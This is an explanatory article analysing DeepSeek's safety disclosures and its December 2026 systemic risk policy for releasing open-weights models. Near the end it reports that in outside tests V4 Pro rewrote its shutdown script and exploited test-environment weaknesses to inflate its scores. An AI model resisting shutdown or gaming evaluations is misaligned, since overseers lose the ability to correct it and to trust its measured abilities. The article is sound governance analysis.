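The main published complaint came from an AI governance researcher, who wrote a critical review for the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained it in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The researcher calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that all of it was static, whereas real attackers keep trying new methods. The criticism is a little too sweeping, because DeepSeek did test jailbreaks. But the company used a fixed set of templates, and nothing in its account suggests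 that it adapted the attacks in response to R1's refusals. This limitation matters most for the 4.3% unsafe rate with the filter on, because a persistent attacker could learn which words trigger a review.

The researcher also complains that DeepSeek did not say exactly where its training data came from, whether the data raised copyright problems, or who is responsible when the model produces something harmful. The last question is especially awkward for an open model. DeepSeek advises developers to add filters, but the paper does not say who should be responsible for the harm if they don't.

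The paper largely confirms what critics had said about the downloadable model's safeguards. DeepSeek's 85.9% is not far from the 94% that CAISI later measured for an updated R1, although the tests used different prompts. The paper gives DeepSeek a better defence of its hosted service, where the filter stopped most of the harmful answers in the company's own tests. Cisco and CAISI did not set out to measure that filter, so their results neither support nor refute this defence.

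The paper does less to answer the governance charge. It includes part of what a system card would contain, which undercuts the claim that DeepSeek told the public nothing about R1's safety, but this information came too late to help anyone decide whether to download the model at its release. The paper also isn't a safety framework, because DeepSeek doesn't commit in it to testing later models for severe risks.

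## What has DeepSeek published since, and is it a safety framework?

DeepSeek did not immediately start publishing safety reports regularly after the *Nature* paper. In the first week of December 2025, less than three months after the paper appeared, the company released the full version of V3.2, which had been out in an experimental version since September. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the system card did not mention any safety testing before release. Anyone could download the weights of the model, which DeepSeek itself described as only slightly behind the best American ones.

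Hashim acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results, and he thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. He also knew of few concrete cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, apart from some reported cyberattacks. But he argued that models will eventually become capable enough to be dangerous, and that a developer that skips testing won't notice until the weights are out. His example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The official copy was eventually taken down, but other copies still circulate.

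His evidence was something missing from a document, which supports a charge of secrecy better than one of negligence. There is also some sign that DeepSeek tests in private. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The scope and timing of the evaluation remained unknown. The Post's report dates from September 2025, so it can't show that DeepSeek tested the model it released in December.

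Chang and Hsiao say Beijing's caution drives companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. That may explain DeepSeek's silence, but it doesn't help people decide whether to trust the model.

DeepSeek became more open in November 2026, when Concordia AI published the assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned. The assessment covered the severe risks that the *Nature* paper had left out. Eight days later, DeepSeek published a policy on how it will handle those risks.

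### What the December 2026 policy requires

The *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* is a 12-page document that DeepSeek posted on its website on 3 December 2026. It covers four risk domains:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves and models that people can no longer correct or shut down

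These domains take in most of the dangers for which the Future of Life Institute had found no tests of R1.

The Zhidongxi journalist 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the policy in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. In each domain, DeepSeek will ask what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Ability and inclination are separate questions because a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so.

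DeepSeek will then estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and record how uncertain those estimates are. It will also record how much risk the release adds to what already exists (its marginal contribution) and its cumulative contribution. The cumulative measure could matter a great deal for open models, because small risks from many releases may add up to a large one.

DeepSeek will approve hosted and open-weights releases separately, so a model approved for the app doesn't automatically qualify for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models*, 2026). The company says it remains committed to open weights, which it credits with speeding up research, letting outsiders inspect models and letting users keep their data on their own machines.

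To decide whether to publish a model's weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weights model and the leading closed models available through an API. It then assigns the model one of three levels in each risk domain.

| Level | How the model compares in that domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weights model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
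| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weights model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis; apply safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after download; test without external filters; consider a phased release; get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show through a red-line analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line by a safety margin; record that margin internally; get the ethics committee's approval |

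A red-line analysis assesses how close a model comes, after safeguards, to a level of risk that no released model should reach. For its red lines, DeepSeek refers to categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia therefore helped define the red lines, and DeepSeek also paid it to test a model. These two roles don't discredit Concordia's findings, but a second outside evaluator would make them more convincing.

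TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each risk area. If a DeepSeek model trailed the American leaders in mathematics, biology and most other subjects but equaled them at finding and exploiting software flaws, it would be L3 for cyberattacks even if it were L1 for everything else. DeepSeek could still offer the model through its hosted service if it passed the separate assessment for that channel.

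According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek would have to test a model without filters and document a safety margin below the red line for cyberattacks before publishing its weights. It could also consider how defenders would benefit from running the model on their own machines. If it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, it would not go ahead with the release, and could then pause it, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

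### Testing, approval and disclosure

DeepSeek says it will test every model it considers for open release in all four domains, without the filters its hosted service uses. For the *Nature* paper, it had already tested R1 with and without filters, but on ordinary harmful requests rather than frontier risks. Under the new policy, DeepSeek can no longer use a good result with the filter on to justify publishing the weights.

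However, removing the filter reproduces only part of what someone who downloads the model can do. That person can also fine-tune it, and neither the reported conditions nor the *Nature* paper includes a fine-tuning test. Without that test, DeepSeek could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability and place a model at too low a level.

The policy also says that DeepSeek filters its training data, trains models to behave safely and protects their weights from theft. After releasing a model, the company says it will follow news and research about the model and accept reports of problems. It also says that its licences and terms of use cover the harms in the four domains. Those licences and terms are a weak safeguard for open models, because DeepSeek mostly releases them under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people use them for. Even if separate terms forbid an attack, a criminal with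 a copy of the weights has little reason to obey them.

A new AI science and technology ethics committee will oversee the policy and carry it out. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to release the weights of any L2 or L3 model. The policy also keeps the teams that evaluate models organisationally independent of those that manage releases.

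That independence makes it harder for someone with a launch deadline to soften a test result. But the committee that makes the final decision includes people from the model and product teams, who may well want the release to go ahead. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but apparently doesn't have to. An outside member with a vote would be a stronger check.

DeepSeek's promise about system cards, which it calls model cards, is the easiest for outsiders to check. It says it will publish one with every general-purpose model and include a statement confirming that it evaluated the model under the policy. The statement will name the risk domains covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release decision. A card like that would have answered Hashim's complaint about V3.2. If the next card lacks the statement, DeepSeek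 will have broken its promise.

### Does this count as a safety framework?

DeepSeek's document meets the definition of a safety framework. It names four domains of severe risk to test for, and it uses red lines and comparisons with other models as triggers for extra analysis, committee approval or a refusal to release. The claim that DeepSeek has no published framework was true until 3 December 2026. The failing grade the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek in July predates the framework.

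It is less clear whether the framework is strong, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. The policy therefore sets out actions but not the exact results that would trigger them. Two honest evaluators could look at the same hacking scores and disagree about whether a model has "reached" the frontier or how large a safety margin is enough.

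Fixed numbers would make it harder for DeepSeek to move its threshold quietly after seeing a result, but they would not remove the need for judgement. Benchmarks go out of date, and scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. Concordia AI saw V4 Pro sometimes search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem as intended, which can inflate a score. A model that refuses to attempt a dangerous task will look less capable than it is. Fixed numbers also don't guarantee good safeguards, as xAI's record with Grok 4 showed.

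The bigger weakness is that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models. It must record the margin internally, so staff and perhaps regulators could examine it later. The public will get a summary and the reasons for the release, which may be enough to spot an obvious omission but not to check the reasoning. DeepSeek has good reason to keep some of this private, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. It could show the full analysis to an outside evaluator and publish the evaluator's conclusion, but it has made no reported commitment to do so.

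The levels also apply only to releases, so they would not stop DeepSeek from training a dangerous model and using it internally, where loss of control could in principle begin. DeepSeek's security measures address the theft of such a model, but not what the model might do inside the company. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the Yicai journalist 刘 (2026) presents the policy as part of a wider trend towards safety governance and gives two American examples, both about training. OpenAI said in November that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model to January. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no rule for pausing training.

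### Does the bar drift as rivals improve?

DeepSeek sets its levels by comparison, so they depend partly on what other companies release. For example, if the best open model scores 50 out of 100 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80, a DeepSeek model that scores 60 is L2. The company must then carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval before publishing the weights. If a rival releases an open model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer requires either step, even though it is just as useful to an attacker as before.

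The same thing happens at the top. A model that scores 80 is L3 today, but it will be L2 at most once the leading closed models reach 95. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. If DeepSeek stays that far behind in every domain, its strictest rule may never apply, because the standard will have risen by the time its models match today's best American ones.

The argument for a moving bar is that it tracks marginal risk. A criminal who can already download a model that scores 65 gains little from one that scores 60, while withholding the weaker model would somewhat disadvantage researchers and businesses. If two open-model developers both follow the rule, it also prevents them from leapfrogging each other without any checks, because whichever takes the lead must do the extra analysis.

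This works only if somebody examined the stronger model properly. If a careless developer publishes the weights of a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker model as L1 without a red-line analysis, even if its model crosses the line too. The second model could still add to the danger, because it might be cheaper to run, better at a particular task or easier to retrain. DeepSeek's promise to consider cumulative risk, and to stop any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable, could prevent such a release. But a safer rule would require a red-line analysis whenever a model approaches a fixed level of dangerous ability, regardless of how rival models score.

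The bar can also become stricter. If American developers slow down or keep their best models private, the leading models available through a programming interface will improve more slowly, and DeepSeek will reach L3 sooner. Filters on those closed models could have a similar effect by lowering their scores, which would make DeepSeek's unfiltered model appear closer to the frontier than it is. DeepSeek's standards therefore depend partly on what its competitors do.

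### How would the policy treat V4 Pro?

DeepSeek released the August version of V4 Pro before it published the policy, but Concordia AI's results show roughly how the levels would work. Concordia placed the model's dangerous abilities below those of the best open-weights model in every area, so V4 Pro would probably be L1 in every area on ability alone. DeepSeek could then publish its weights after the standard assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

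Yet this model often rewrote its shutdown script in Concordia's staged tests, and it isn't clear that such behaviour would raise its level. Yicai Global describes L1 in terms of capabilities, while 程 describes it in terms of assessed risk, which could also include what a model tends to do. If the levels measure only ability, a fairly weak model with unsafe tendencies will get the lightest treatment, even though Concordia AI warns that a model with weaker dangerous abilities is not necessarily safer to deploy.

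### Early reactions

Journalists had responded to the policy by 5 December, two days after its publication, but no independent expert assessment appears to have been published. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep self-imposed safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. 程 asks whether DeepSeek can keep up its testing without filters, how it will measure a safety margin, and whether it will respond in time to warning signs after a release.

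ChinaTechNews writes that users abroad may find that DeepSeek offers its strongest models only through its hosted service. It adds that organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act may still have to test downloaded models themselves before using them in high-risk applications.

DeepSeek does not appear to have released a model under the policy yet.
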